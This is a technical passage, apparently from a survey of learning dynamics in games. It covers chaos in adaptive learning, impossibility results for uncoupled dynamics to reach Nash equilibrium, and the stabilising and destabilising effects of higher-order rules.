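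The argument about the logarithm explains why this does not remove chaos. The sum of $a_t(x_t - b)$ is bounded, so its average goes to zero and the rate approaches a constant. If this constant is large, the drivers eventually use almost the same map as before. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove that the adaptive process is still chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke when the population is large enough. Their proof matches different starting points to different infinite sequences of zeros and ones, because the period-three theorem does not apply directly to a map that changes from round to round and depends on the entire history.

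If the learning rates shrink to zero but their sum is infinite, the share converges to $b$ from any starting point where both routes are in use. As the rates shrink, the slope at equilibrium eventually stays between 0 and 1, so the drivers stop overshooting.

### Chaos that survives small steps

In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer found chaos in a model of learning in rock-paper-scissors. The model runs in continuous time, so the chaos cannot be removed by taking smaller steps. Winning pays 1 and losing pays $-1$, but a tie pays $\varepsilon$ to one player and $-\varepsilon$ to the other. The game is still zero-sum, and for small $\varepsilon$ its equilibrium is still to play each action with equal probability. The players add up each action's past payoffs, weighting old and recent ones equally, and choose according to the totals.

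In zero-sum games, the sum of the two players' Kullback–Leibler divergences from the equilibrium stays constant under this process, so the players never get closer to the equilibrium by this measure. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the motion around the equilibrium is regular. For other values of $\varepsilon$, it is regular from some starting points and chaotic from others.

This chaos depends on perfect memory. Players who gradually forget past payoffs behave like logit players with a finite $\beta$, as in Galla's batch rule, and perfect memory corresponds to the limit of infinite $\beta$. In a zero-sum game, the Lyapunov argument of the previous section gives convergence for any finite $\beta$ if the steps are small enough.

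In other games, forgetting does not always make learning converge. Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer (2013) generated two-player games with many actions and random payoffs, varying the correlation between the players' payoffs. The players used a logit rule with gradual forgetting. In terms of $\beta$ as defined here, learning reached a unique fixed point when $\beta$ was low. When $\beta$ was high, learning reached one of very many stable fixed points if the payoffs were positively correlated, and often cycled or became chaotic if they were negatively correlated. Some of the chaotic motion had so many dimensions that it was practically random.

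The contraction test is very conservative for these games. With $N$ actions per player and independent payoffs with standard deviation 1, a rough random-matrix calculation suggests that learning loses stability at a $\beta$ proportional to $\sqrt N$. The influences partly cancel because they have different signs. The condition $\omega\theta < 2$ instead uses the largest influence, so its limit on $\beta$ falls slowly as $N$ grows and is only about 0.3 with 100 actions.

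### Uncoupled rules

A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on that player's own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic rule of this kind leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. They assume that the rule uses no state other than the current strategies, that it stops at equilibria, and that small deviations from equilibrium grow or shrink exponentially.

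The proof uses Jordan's game, in which player 1 is indifferent whenever player 2 plays both actions with equal probability. Slightly changing the payoffs of players 2 and 3 can make any strategies of players 1 and 3 near the original equilibrium part of the new game's unique equilibrium, while player 2 still plays both actions with equal probability. Player 1's learning rule must leave player 1's strategy unchanged at this new equilibrium. Since player 1 does not know the others' payoffs, the rule must also leave it unchanged at the same strategies in the original game.

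Near the original equilibrium, player 1's adjustment therefore depends only on player 2's strategy, to first order. The same argument applies to the other players, so the Jacobian of the adjustment rule has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & p & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & q \\ r & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are the cube roots of $pqr$. The assumptions exclude $pqr = 0$, so at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part and the equilibrium is unstable.

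Logit learning can converge in Jordan's game when $\beta < 4$ because it violates one of these assumptions. In the nearby games used in the proof, it stops at quantal response equilibria instead of Nash equilibria.

Milionis and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for some games, no continuous rule that determines the next strategies from the current ones has exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run states. The theorem covers discrete and continuous time, and the rules need not be uncoupled. The games in the proof are degenerate, meaning that they involve special coincidences among payoffs. For sufficiently accurate approximate equilibria, however, they also prove that the failure occurs in a set of games with positive measure, so it does not depend on such coincidences.

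### Higher-order rules

Both theorems assume that the state consists only of the current strategies. A higher-order rule also keeps other information, such as an average of past payoffs or an estimate of their trend. Sanders and colleagues study an example in which each player's strategy is pulled towards an average of that player's past strategies. This makes gradient play converge in two-player matching pennies if the parameters are suitable. Otherwise, the strategies spiral outwards until they reach the boundary and then usually repeat a cycle.

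Anticipating payoffs can stabilise Jordan's game. Suppose that without anticipation, a deviation evolves at a rate $\mu$, which may be complex. If the players respond to current payoffs plus $\gamma$ times their rate of change, the new rate $s$ satisfies $s = \mu(1 + \gamma s)$, so

$$s = \frac{\mu}{1 - \gamma\mu}.$$

For gradient play in Jordan's game, the unstable rates are $\mu = \frac m2(1 \pm i\sqrt3)$, where $m$ depends on the payoffs. The real part of $s$ is negative if $\gamma > 1/(2m)$, so with enough anticipation the players spiral into the equilibrium, even though they do not know one another's payoffs.

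The right amount of anticipation depends on the game. If we multiply player 1's payoffs by a small enough positive number, the equilibrium stays the same, but $m$ falls so far that a fixed $\gamma$ is too small. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves more generally that, for any given linear higher-order gradient rule, some rescaled version of Jordan's game has an equilibrium that is unstable under that rule.

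Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, study equilibria in which every player uses every action and the matrix of payoff responses is invertible. They show that if the rule may be chosen for each game, then for every such equilibrium some uncoupled higher-order rule converges to it from nearby. The rule still works if the payoffs change slightly. They extend the result to players who observe only their own realised payoffs.

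The guarantee is local and requires a rule chosen to suit the game. Toonsi and Shamma also prove that no rule in their class works for all games. They construct pairs of games such that any rule in the class that is stable at one game's mixed equilibrium is unstable at the other's.

Some equilibria also require an additional component that is itself unstable. Such a component can prevent a player from learning the best response even when payoffs are constant, which is much easier than learning against adapting opponents.

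*Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, from August 2026, examines what stable components can achieve in a population game. The players add up past payoffs and combine the totals with the output of a stable linear filter, which processes recent payoffs. Suppose a deviation from a mixed equilibrium grows at a positive real rate $\lambda$ without the filter. With a filter that has transfer function $g$, any solution of

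$$\frac1s + g(s) = \frac1\lambda$$

is a new growth rate. The left-hand side goes to infinity as $s$ falls to zero, and to zero as $s$ becomes large. It must equal $1/\lambda$ at some positive $s$, so no stable filter can make the equilibrium stable. Jordan's game does not meet this condition, because its unstable rates are complex.

A filter can also make learning unstable in a game where ordinary learning converges. For a filter that is not passive, meaning that its response partly opposes its input at some frequency, the paper constructs a strictly monotone game with an unstable equilibrium. In its three-action example, play circles the equilibrium and deviations grow by about 5% per unit of time.

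Stability is possible again if the learning rule does not have to stop at Nash equilibria. The same paper proves that if the rule gives older payoffs gradually less weight, every continuously differentiable population game has a locally stable logit equilibrium when $\beta$ is small enough.
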